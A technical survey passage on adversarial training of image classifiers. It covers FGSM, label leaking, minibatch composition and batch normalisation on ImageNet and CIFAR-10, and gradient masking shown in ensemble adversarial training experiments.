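Kurakin and colleagues later checked this network for another flaw, which they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so a network trained on FGSM examples might learn to infer the label from the perturbation itself. A label counts as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when it does not. The effect was strongest at ε = 0.3, where 79 of 10,000 labels leaked, too few to account for the fall from 89.4% to 17.9%.

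### Random noise as a control

Random noise takes less computation than adversarial perturbations because it needs no extra gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks with two kinds of noise, then attacked them with FGSM. The error rate was 86.2% when +ε or −ε was added at random to each pixel during training, and 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. It had been 89.4% without noise, so neither kind gave any real protection.

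As the linear explanation predicts, random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out. The three-pixel image has eight equally likely patterns of ±0.25. One is the worst case, and four increase the margin. An MNIST digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ patterns, or about 10²³⁶. If the classifier is linear and all its weights are the same size, random noise reaches half the worst-case shift only when at least three quarters of the pixels move the harmful way, which happens less than once in 10⁴² draws.

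A noisy training image is therefore hardly more difficult than the clean one, and is often easier. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a search among these noisy images for the few that are hard for the network to classify. Nøkland added that a network has limited capacity. Training with noise pushes the decision boundary away from each image in every direction, which may use up capacity needed in the few directions where the boundary is dangerously close.

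Miyato and colleagues ran a similar control but measured accuracy on new data. They made two small artificial datasets, each with 16 training points in 100 dimensions, and replaced their chosen perturbation with a random one of fixed length. Over 50 repetitions, adversarial training and their label-free version both led to far fewer test errors than random perturbations did. In the examples they plotted, random perturbations produced a sensible decision boundary on one dataset and a poor one on the other.

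### Minibatches without clean images

Nøkland dropped the clean term in October 2015. He pointed out that ordinary backpropagation stops at the first hidden layer, although one more step would give the pixel gradient, and he used that gradient to perturb every training image. On MNIST, with ε = 0.08, the error on the clean training images still went to zero, even though the network never trained on them. The extra pass made each epoch about 70% longer. This is close to the 67% increase expected if the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight gradients each take one unit of time, since ordinary training then needs three units and Nøkland's method needs five.

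His test of robustness was mild. He computed FGSM perturbations on a separate, ordinarily trained network, then tested two other networks on the perturbed images, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. Their error rates were 22% and 4% at ε = 0.25, and 47% and 18% at ε = 0.5. An attacker with access to the adversarially trained network's own gradient might have caused more errors.

Huang and colleagues published a similar method a month later. Their minibatches also held only adversarial examples, but they limited the L2 norm of the perturbation and so moved each image along the gradient rather than its sign. For testing they added a slightly stronger attack, which uses a linear approximation of the network's probability for every class to find the closest wrong class, then moves the image towards it. This attack takes one gradient per class, so it was too slow for them to use in training.

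These are their results under the stronger attack, with an L2 budget of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. "Mixed" is the method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | Ordinary | 97.7% | 7.4% |
| | Mixed | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| | Adversarial only | 99.0% | 86.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Ordinary | 99.1% | 50.1% |
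| | Mixed | 99.4% | 90.4% |
| | Adversarial only | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Ordinary | 85.0% | 41.0% |
| | Mixed | 85.6% | 73.4% |
| | Adversarial only | 86.4% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, with batch normalisation | Ordinary | 88.7% | 73.8% |
| | Mixed | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| | Adversarial only | 89.0% | 75.9% |

Training on adversarial examples alone performs better under attack in every comparison, but it is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from leaving out the clean images. Huang and colleagues trained their method on L2 perturbations, the kind they used for testing, while the standard mixed method uses sign perturbations. In the first MNIST comparison, the ordinary network also had only 100 units per layer, against 500 for the other two. An L2 norm of 1.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each pixel by only about 0.054, so these scores are not comparable with the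 17.9% error at ε = 0.25.

On CIFAR-10, batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the statistics of each minibatch, raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 41.0% to 73.8% without any adversarial training. That is about as much as adversarial training achieved without batch normalisation. The network may have become more robust, or it may have become harder to attack with a single linear approximation. These tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

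Demyanov and colleagues had already found in February 2015 that mixed and adversarial-only training are closely related when ε is small. The increase in loss that FGSM causes is then roughly proportional to ε. Averaging the clean and adversarial losses halves that increase, so the mixed objective at ε is approximately the adversarial loss at ε/2. For the three-pixel classifier, the mixed loss at ε = 0.25 is 0.404 and the adversarial loss at ε = 0.125 is 0.383. In Demyanov and colleagues' MNIST experiments, both versions had an error of 0.89%, and the best ε was 0.05 for mixed training and 0.03 for adversarial-only training. Comparing the two at the same ε therefore partly measures the effect of weaker versus stronger adversarial training.

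Huang and colleagues also tried perturbing a hidden layer instead of the image, as Szegedy and colleagues had done in 2013 with good results. On the two-layer MNIST network, this training gave 64.6% accuracy under the stronger attack, compared with 86.2% for training on perturbed images. They found that a small change to the pixels grew into a much larger change at the hidden layer, beyond what the network had trained for. Goodfellow and colleagues had found a different problem. A network whose hidden units have no upper limit can make their values so large that a perturbation of fixed size hardly matters. They usually found it better to perturb the image.

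### The method as robust optimisation

Robust optimisation looks for solutions that remain good when the data are slightly wrong. It minimises the cost under the worst values the data could take within a given "uncertainty set". Shaham and colleagues applied this to neural networks by using the perturbation budget around each training image as the uncertainty set, so that training minimises the sum of the worst-case losses over all images. Huang and colleagues independently arrived at the same kind of objective. Shaham and colleagues did not compute the exact maximum, but took one gradient step on the pixels to raise the loss, then one on the weights to lower it. Under an L∞ budget, the pixel step is FGSM. Under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, and changing that one pixel caused the network to misclassify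 some of their MNIST digits.

They described the 2014 mixed objective as a variant of this scheme, but strictly it fits only when α = 0, because their updates never use the clean images.

To test the scheme, Shaham and colleagues collected 1,203 perturbed MNIST digits that an ordinary network got wrong. After retraining with an L∞ budget, the network classified 80.0% of them correctly. An L2 budget gave 76.6%, and an L1 budget 33.8%. On 1,712 perturbed CIFAR-10 images, the L∞ version scored 65.0%. Since the perturbations were computed on the network before retraining, this too was an easier test than a new attack on the retrained network. They also ran FGSM using each retrained network's own gradient, and the retrained networks were more robust than the ordinary one.

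This objective defines what a defence should minimise, and it makes it easier to see that training can lower the loss under FGSM while the worst-case loss stays high. Goodfellow and colleagues had described their adversarial loss as an upper bound on the average loss under uniform noise, but that bound too is guaranteed only if the attack finds the true maximum.

None of these experiments could reveal such a gap, because every attack in them used gradients only at the clean image. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) later measured it with PGD, the multi-step attack, in *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*. They trained an MNIST network on the mixed objective with FGSM at ε = 0.2 and α = 0.2, so the adversarial examples had 80% of the weight. The network classified 94.9% of the test images correctly under FGSM and 6.1% under PGD, which took 20 steps of 0.01 and so could not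 change any pixel by more than the same 0.2.

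## From 2016: composing minibatches for ImageNet

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues extended adversarial training from MNIST and CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3 for about 150,000 updates on 50 machines, each with its own minibatches of 32 images. They had to decide how many images to perturb, by how much and with which attack. The resulting network resisted one-step attacks and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images, but multi-step attacks still defeated it. Later researchers found that the mix of clean and adversarial images also interacts with batch normalisation. This interaction can weaken a defence or, with some changes, improve clean accuracy.

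### Algorithm 1

Kurakin and colleagues set out their procedure in seven lines, in which m is the number of images in a minibatch and k is the number the program perturbs.

1. Give the network random initial weights.
2. Begin a loop over lines 3 to 6.
3. Read m images from the training set.
4. Generate adversarial versions of the first k images, using the network's current weights.
5. Form a new minibatch from these k adversarial images and the other m − k images, which stay clean.
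6. Take one training step on the new minibatch.
7. Leave the loop when training has converged.

In Algorithm 1, each adversarial image replaces its clean original, so the minibatch stays the same size, whereas the 2014 method kept both images. With m = 32 and k = 16, the attack adds a forward and a backward pass for 16 of the 32 images, so an update takes about one and a half times as much computation as in ordinary training, rather than twice as much.

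The loss for the new minibatch is

[Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) over the clean images + λ Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over the adversarial images] / [(m − k) + λk].

The constant λ is the weight of one adversarial image relative to one clean image, so k sets the number of adversarial images and λ sets the influence of each. Kurakin and colleagues used λ = 0.3. The 16 clean images then have a total weight of 16, and the 16 adversarial images have a total weight of 4.8. The adversarial images therefore make up half the minibatch but carry 4.8/20.8, or about 23%, of the weight in the loss, compared with 50% in the 2014 experiments.

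### How many images to perturb

To choose k, they trained networks with different numbers of adversarial images per minibatch and tested them with the same kind of one-step attack they had used in training. The second column gives the adversarial images' share of the weight at λ = 0.3.

| k (of 32) | Share of the weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
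| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

A few adversarial images per minibatch provide most of the resistance. Four images, with 4% of the weight in the loss, raise accuracy at ε = 16 from 29.7% to 65.8% without visibly lowering clean accuracy. Beyond k = 16, accuracy under attack hardly changes, while clean accuracy falls by up to another 1.3 points. With 50,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and the fall in clean accuracy from k = 0 to k = 32 is much larger than that.

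Huang and colleagues had perturbed whole minibatches on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without losing clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues considered k = 16 a reasonable compromise. The table supports that choice only for one-step attacks, because a stronger attack might have ranked the six networks differently.

### The size and target of each perturbation

Networks trained at a single ε became robust only to that value, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new ε for each image. They took the absolute value of a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated at 16. About half the perturbations were therefore smaller than 5, and more than 70% were smaller than 8.

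A network trained only at ε = 16 could resist attacks of that size but not attacks at ε = 2, even though every perturbation allowed at 2 is also allowed at 16. The likely reason is that a one-step attack moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, so training at ε = 16 never includes the smaller changes.

Networks trained with a multi-step attack, which can end anywhere within the budget, specialise less in the budget they were trained on. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. At a test budget of 2/255, the network trained at 8/255 scored 75.82%, not far below the 79.28% scored by the network trained at 2/255. At 8/255, the network trained at 2/255 scored only 28.68%, compared with 43.10% for the one trained at 8/255. Drawing ε uniformly at random during training gave 39.21% at 8/255, but raised clean accuracy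 from 84.07% to 87.59%. Random budgets therefore still reduce resistance to large perturbations somewhat, while improving accuracy on clean and slightly perturbed images.

For the attack itself, Kurakin and colleagues preferred a variant of FGSM that pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class. They used the class y_LL to which the network currently gives the lowest probability:

δ = −ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL)).

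The minus sign makes the step lower the loss for the label y_LL, which raises that class's probability. They compared this least-likely-class attack with several alternatives after 90,000 updates, using FGSM for the test:

| Perturbation used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 36.7% |
| FGSM with the true label | 74.9% | 83.2% |
| FGSM with the predicted label | 76.4% | 40.0% |
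| One step that makes the network less certain | 76.4% | 54.8% |
| One step towards a random class | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.2% |
| Random +ε or −ε at each pixel | 76.5% | 32.7% |

Steps towards a random class and towards the least likely class worked about equally well. Random noise gave no protection, just as it had given none on MNIST in 2014. FGSM with the predicted label gave hardly any, even though the predicted label is usually the true one. The paper does not explain why.

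They also delayed the start of adversarial training. Training on clean images alone for the first 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 updates changed the final clean accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. The longer delays reduced accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4 points. They chose 10,000 for convenience, because many experiments could then start from the same partly trained network.

With these settings, the final network had a clean accuracy of 77.6%, compared with 78.4% after ordinary training. Under the least-likely-class attack at ε = 16, its accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 29.5% after ordinary training. A deeper version with two more Inception blocks lost slightly less clean accuracy (78.7% to 78.1%) and reached 74.4% under attack. Kurakin and colleagues also varied the number of filters in each layer from half to twice the usual number. Larger adversarially trained networks had accuracy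 under one-step attacks that was closer to their clean accuracy.

### Label leaking

The network trained with ordinary FGSM scored 83.2% under attack and 74.9% on clean images, as if the attack had helped it. In a longer experiment, Kurakin and colleagues tested two networks, each with the attack used in its own training:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
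|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

They attributed the first row to label leaking, which had been only a minor effect in the MNIST network of 2014. FGSM perturbations are simple and predictable enough for a network to recognise. In the three-pixel classifier of the earlier sections, FGSM lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second if the label is 1, and does the opposite if the label is −1. A more flexible network could learn to predict the label from these two patterns instead of from the picture. In a deep network the perturbation also depends on the image, so the patterns are less regular, but they may still be recognisable.

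The remedy is to compute perturbations from only the image and the network, without the true label, so that they can't add any information about the label. For training, Kurakin and colleagues recommended targeting the least likely class or a random class. For testing, they recommended replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's own prediction. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks, perhaps because their perturbations are more varied.

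Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, disputed this explanation. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with Algorithm 1 and the least-likely-class attack. This attack does not use the true label, so the network could not have learned to infer true labels from the training perturbations. It still scored 95.2% under FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 92.3% on clean images.

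Na and colleagues measured the correlation between the pixel gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its FGSM version, using a 20-layer network trained the same way. The average correlation became slightly negative for ε between about 1 and 3. In that range, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss, so a larger perturbation can do less harm than a smaller one.

Under this explanation, the true label may still matter because the test attack uses it. FGSM is designed to make the true label less likely, so once the gradient has reversed, the same step makes that label more likely and helps the network. A failed step towards the least likely class would only make that class even less likely. This would explain why accuracy rises above the clean level mainly under attacks that use the true label.

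Some results from 2016 also support Na and colleagues. In the test of k, the network with k = 16 scored 73.8% at ε = 2 but 76.1% at ε = 8, although neither training nor testing used the true label to compute perturbations. Accuracy under the worst perturbations can't rise with ε, because the larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one. The attack at ε = 8 must therefore have missed perturbations that it had found at ε = 2. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) defines label leaking as this kind of rise, so by that definition the network with k = 16 also shows label leaking.

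*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that both networks trained with FGSM and networks trained with the least-likely-class attack classified FGSM examples more accurately than clean images. Avoiding the true label in training evidently did not fully prevent this effect. In the same experiments, starting each one-step attack from a random point near the image largely prevented it.

### Failure against multi-step attacks

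Kurakin and colleagues also tested their network with multi-step versions of both attacks, which moved each pixel by 1 per step and took 20 steps at ε = 16.

| Multi-step attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the least likely class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Away from the true label | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
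| | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At ε = 16, adversarial training raised accuracy under the multi-step least-likely-class attack only from 0.7% to 1.5%. Against the other attack, the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Its 23.2% accuracy in the last row doesn't show robustness, because the least-likely-class attack reduced it to 1.5% with the same budget and number of steps. One-step training had made the one-step test misleading, for reasons researchers worked out in 2017.

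The small loss of clean accuracy in 2016 is therefore a poor guide to how much clean accuracy a truly robust network loses. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and still finds a substantial loss. Its robust ImageNet networks have accuracies of 50% to 84% on clean images and 26% to 64% under AutoAttack at ε = 4.

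Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples. This took a lot of computation and reduced clean accuracy without making the network robust. They suggested that much larger networks might be needed.

They found the transfer results somewhat reassuring. Among four ordinary Inception networks, FGSM examples at ε = 16 that fooled one network also fooled another 47% to 59% of the time. For the multi-step least-likely-class attack, which was the most damaging, the rate was only 9% to 15%, so an attacker without access to the network would have trouble using it.

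That protection is weaker if the attacker knows the training method and can train a similar defended network, even without access to the original's weights. Na and colleagues attacked a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with Algorithm 1, using multi-step examples at ε = 16 from other networks. Its accuracy was 55.8% when the examples came from an ordinary network, but 28.5% when they came from a second network trained with Algorithm 1.

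### Why batch normalisation makes the mix matter

Goodfellow and colleagues developed adversarial training on small networks without batch normalisation. For ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues recommended batch normalisation, but found it important to put clean and adversarial images in the same minibatch.

Batch normalisation works separately on each channel, the output of one filter within a layer. For a value v, it computes

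γ·(v − μ)/σ + β.

During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over the current minibatch. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its other weights. At test time, the program replaces μ and σ with running averages from training, so an image's classification does not depend on the other images tested with it.

During training, the other images in the minibatch affect how the network processes each image. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, but mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on adversarial images. A value of 2 becomes 2 in a clean minibatch and 0.5 in an adversarial one. In an equal mixture, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.66, so the same value becomes about 0.9.

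If clean and adversarial images came in alternate minibatches, batch normalization would use two different sets of statistics during training and a blend of them at test time. Mixing both kinds of image in each minibatch avoids that mismatch, which may be why it worked better in 2016. However, the statistics of a mixed minibatch don't accurately describe either kind of image.

### Separate statistics for clean and adversarial images

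Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, investigated whether this blend weakens a defence. They trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with 30 PGD steps per image and ε = 16, then tested it with a 2,000-step attack. Both attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing any error, so the scores would probably be lower under an attack that accepted any wrong class.

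Training on a clean and an adversarial copy of every image gave 20.9% accuracy under this attack. Removing some of the clean copies raised accuracy, and removing all of them raised it to 39.2%. In 2016, increasing the share of adversarial images from 50% to 100% made almost no difference, but that test used a one-step attack.

Xie and Yuille suspected that the blended statistics were the cause, because clean and adversarial images come from different distributions. They tested this with two kinds of network. One had separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images and shared all its other layers. The other used group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image and so does not depend on the rest of the minibatch.

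| Training images | Normalisation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | One set | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Clean and adversarial | One set | – | 20.9% |
| Clean and adversarial | Two sets, adversarial set used in testing | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Clean and adversarial | Group normalisation | 67.5% | 39.0% |

Both changes recovered nearly all the robustness while keeping the clean images. Group normalisation also gave the best clean accuracy of the three robust networks, though still far below the 78.9% from ordinary training.

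The accuracy of the network trained on mixed images with a single set of normalisation statistics also depended much more on the strength of the training attack. It fell from 20.9% with 30 attack steps to 3.2% with 10, and to about zero with 5. With 5 steps, the network trained only on adversarial images still reached 35.9%, and the one with separate normalisation reached 31.2%.

Xie and Yuille noted some exceptions, reporting that a single set of statistics seemed sufficient on ImageNet at ε = 8 and that other researchers had found the same for smaller datasets. They suggested that clean and adversarial images differ less in these cases. Later tests on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack make this exception doubtful, at least for small images.

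### AdvProp: adversarial images for clean accuracy

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Tan and colleagues used separate normalisation for a different purpose. Their method, AdvProp, treats adversarial images as extra training data that may improve accuracy on clean images.

For each clean minibatch, AdvProp first generates adversarial versions with PGD, using an auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers. It then runs the clean images through the main set and the adversarial images through the auxiliary set, adds the two losses, and updates the weights. The two paths share all weights except those in the normalisation layers. The auxiliary set adds only 0.5% more parameters to EfficientNet-B7, and AdvProp discards it after training.

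AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet from 84.5% to 85.2%. For the larger EfficientNet-B8, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.5%, the best result at the time without extra training data. The benefit of separate normalisation is clearest on ResNets, trained here with five PGD steps at ε = 4:

| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
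| Mixed, one set of normalisation layers | 73.5% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| AdvProp | 77.1% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 80.1% |

On large EfficientNets, separate normalisation mattered much less. Plain mixing gave EfficientNet-B7 85.1% accuracy, 0.1 points below AdvProp. Xie and colleagues suggested that plain mixing helped here, though it had reduced accuracy in 2016, because their networks were stronger and their ε of 4 was much smaller than the earlier 16. Plain mixing still reduced accuracy on ResNet-200, so they acknowledged that architecture probably matters as well as size.

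The best perturbation size also depended on the network. Raising ε from 1 to 4 in training lowered the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network, from 77.6% to 77.1%, but raised that of EfficientNet-B7 from 85.0% to 85.2%. A small network may not have the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples without losing accuracy on other images.

AdvProp helped more on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that networks often misclassify, it raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%. On Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces an image's texture but keeps its overall shapes, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 26.6%.

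Researchers later applied the idea to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reports that an earlier method of this kind takes up to seven times as long as ordinary training. Its own method saves time by sharing perturbations between images, but a simple version of this consistently reduced clean accuracy.

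### Statistics or learned parameters?

A second set of batch normalisation layers separates the statistics μ and σ for clean and adversarial images, but it also gives each kind of image its own learned scale γ and shift β. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) reports that separate scales and shifts are enough, even with shared statistics. They also work with normalisation layers that do not use minibatch statistics, which suggests that blended statistics are not the whole problem.

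Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested the two changes separately. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with equal weight on clean and adversarial images. When a model had two sets, they tested it with the adversarial set. The first three columns of results are for training and testing at 8/255, and the last is for 16/255.

| Statistics | Scale and shift | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
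|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Separate | Separate | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% | 23.14% |
| Shared | Separate | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Separate | Shared | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% | 10.64% |

Separate scales and shifts work about as well as full separation at both budgets. Separate statistics alone give most of the gain at 8/255, but less than half of it at 16/255. The learned parameters therefore seem more important, though the statistics also matter.

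All four networks look equally robust under 10-step PGD at 8/255, but the first network's accuracy drops from 49.75% to 7.03% under AutoAttack. This is evidence against Xie and Yuille's small-budget exception, because earlier reports that plain mixing was safe on small datasets may have relied on attacks that were too weak.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped the statistics in training, normalising adversarial images with clean statistics and clean images with adversarial ones. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 hardly changed, at 22.40% compared with 22.51%. If each kind of image needed its own statistics, the swap should have lowered accuracy substantially.

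Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in Xie and Yuille's evidence that clean and adversarial images differ greatly inside the network. Xie and Yuille had compared statistics from layers that already followed different learned scales and shifts. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and shifts for both kinds of image, the difference was much smaller, and similar to that between clean images and images with random noise of the same size. They proposed that the network instead has to learn two tasks, accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack, and benefits from some separate parameters for each.

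The path for clean images does not become robust to attacks. The fully separated network at 8/255, tested with the clean set, reached 94.91% accuracy on clean images but 0.10% under AutoAttack. AdvProp keeps only this set, so its higher clean accuracy is not evidence of robustness to attacks.

A defender also cannot use the clean set for clean images and the adversarial set for attacked ones, because there is no reliable way to tell the images apart at test time, as *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out. That paper removes batch normalisation from the network. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) keeps two sets during training but uses the adversarial set for every test image.

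### Mixing ratios and normalisation in 2025–2026

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) follows a scheme close to Algorithm 1, but selects the images expected to influence training most instead of taking the first k. It perturbs only these with PGD, then adds a clean loss over the whole minibatch, multiplied by an adjustable weight λ. In 2016, λ multiplied the adversarial loss instead. Selecting a quarter of the images reduces the attack's computation to about a quarter of the usual amount. Estimates of the images' influence can be unreliable early in training, when the network's predictions are still poor.

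Separate normalisation also remains in use. *SOLAR* (2025) applies it to networks that can run at several widths, with different normalisation parameters for each width. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which trains networks for provable robustness, mostly avoids mixing by running clean images through the network only during a warm-up phase. Adversarial images therefore determine most of the final running statistics. Its attacks use these running statistics, as at test time, while the training loss uses the statistics of the current adversarial minibatch.

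Hou and Liu include clean images in the random choice of ε. Their program picks ε = 0, a clean image, with probability M/(M + N), and otherwise picks one of N nonzero budgets with equal probability. With four nonzero budgets, a fifth of the images would be clean if M = 1, and half if M = 4. The network also takes ε as an input and uses it to adjust the scale and shift of its internal channels. This gives it a continuous range of settings, whereas AdvProp has two sets of layers.

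On CIFAR-10, this network reached 93.85% on clean images and 45.16% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% for a network trained only at 8/255. The comparison favours the new network because its user can choose a setting for each threat level, and a real defender doesn't know the attacker's budget in advance. Hou and Liu report that the network still performs well when the setting doesn't match the attack.

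## 2017: one-step training can hide the gradient

The ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained in 2016 resisted one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. They still expected it to withstand attackers without access to its weights, because multi-step perturbations rarely transferred between networks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this was too optimistic, because one-step perturbations computed on an ordinary network did more damage to the defended network than those computed on the defended network itself. Training had made the defended network's pixel gradient a poor guide to the perturbations that harm it.

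### The argument from poor transfer

The reasoning in 2016 was that the network had learned to resist one-step perturbations, which transfer well. Multi-step perturbations could still defeat it, but an attacker without its weights couldn't compute them, and multi-step perturbations computed on other networks did little harm. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that multi-step attacks overfit to the weights of one network, and concluded that their poor transfer gave "indirect robustness" against attackers without the weights.

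All four networks in the 2016 transfer tests had ordinary training. The argument therefore depended on the assumption that a network that resists one-step perturbations computed from its own gradient also resists those computed from another network's gradient. The 2014 MNIST results were already weak evidence against this assumption.

### Two ways to reach a low training loss

One-step training lowers the loss at a single point near each image, the point x + δ that FGSM computes. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a flexible enough network can make this loss small in two very different ways.

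- The loss is low everywhere within the budget. No harmful perturbation exists, and L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ worst-case loss ≈ 0.
- The loss curves so sharply near the image that the straight-line approximation behind FGSM fails. FGSM then picks a harmless perturbation and misses the harmful ones, so L(θ, x + δ, y) is far below the worst-case loss.

They called the second solution a degenerate minimum and compared it to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

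An invented example with a single pixel illustrates the difference. The budget is ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, and each loss curve consists of straight lines between the values listed:

| Change to the pixel | −8 | −4 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a robust network | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Loss of a degenerate network | 2.30 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

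Both curves slope upwards at zero, so FGSM raises the pixel by 8 in both cases. For the robust network, this is the worst perturbation, with a loss of 0.46. For the degenerate network, the loss rises for one unit and then falls to 0.10, which is lower than on the clean image. Its worst perturbation is −8, where the loss is 2.30 and the correct class has a probability of 10%. The degenerate network therefore has the lower FGSM loss (0.10 against 0.46), although its worst-case loss is five times as high.

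Although such a solution exists, training may not find it. Each weight update is computed with the perturbation held fixed, so it is not directly optimized to weaken the next attack. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks reach such a solution.

The general name for this failure is gradient masking. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a 2017 contest, describes it as breaking the attacker's search without moving the decision boundaries much. Some defences do this on purpose, for example by replacing smooth units with hard thresholds, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Adversarial training often does it unintentionally. Because the boundaries have barely moved, a perturbation computed on another network with similar boundaries can still cross them.

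### Evidence from ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 network from 2016 and trained an Inception ResNet v2 in the same way, using the one-step least-likely-class attack with ε = 16/256.

They first measured how close this attack came to the worst-case loss, which they estimated with a multi-step attack. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached 19% of the estimated maximum for an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% for the adversarially trained one. For Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%. The paper says that the attack gets "within" 19% of the optimum, but the figures must be shares, because a fall to 7% would otherwise mean a better attack. The true maximum is at least as high as the estimate, so the true shares are no higher than these.

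The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.13 for the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. In the trained model, the gradient at the clean image was therefore almost unrelated to the direction a longer search would take. The average size of the gradient also rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which rules out the more reassuring explanation that the loss had simply become flat around each image.

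The transfer tests used 10,000 images. The last two columns give error rates under the one-step attack:

| Network | Clean error | Perturbations computed on the network itself | Perturbations computed on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% |
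| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% |

An attacker with full access to the trained Inception v3 would do better using Inception v4's gradient than the model's own. The gap between the two error rates is almost ten points, about twenty times the standard error of either figure. One-step training lowered the error on transferred perturbations a little, from 43.8% to 36.3%, but this is a small part of the improvement that the white-box column suggests.

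A network could also score well by learning to recognise FGSM-like patterns while its gradient stayed informative. In that case, perturbations computed on it should still harm other networks. But perturbations from the adversarially trained Inception v3 gave the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 an error rate of only 30.8%, compared with 38.0% for those from the ordinary Inception v3. So training had weakened the attack itself, as expected if it had led to the degenerate solution.

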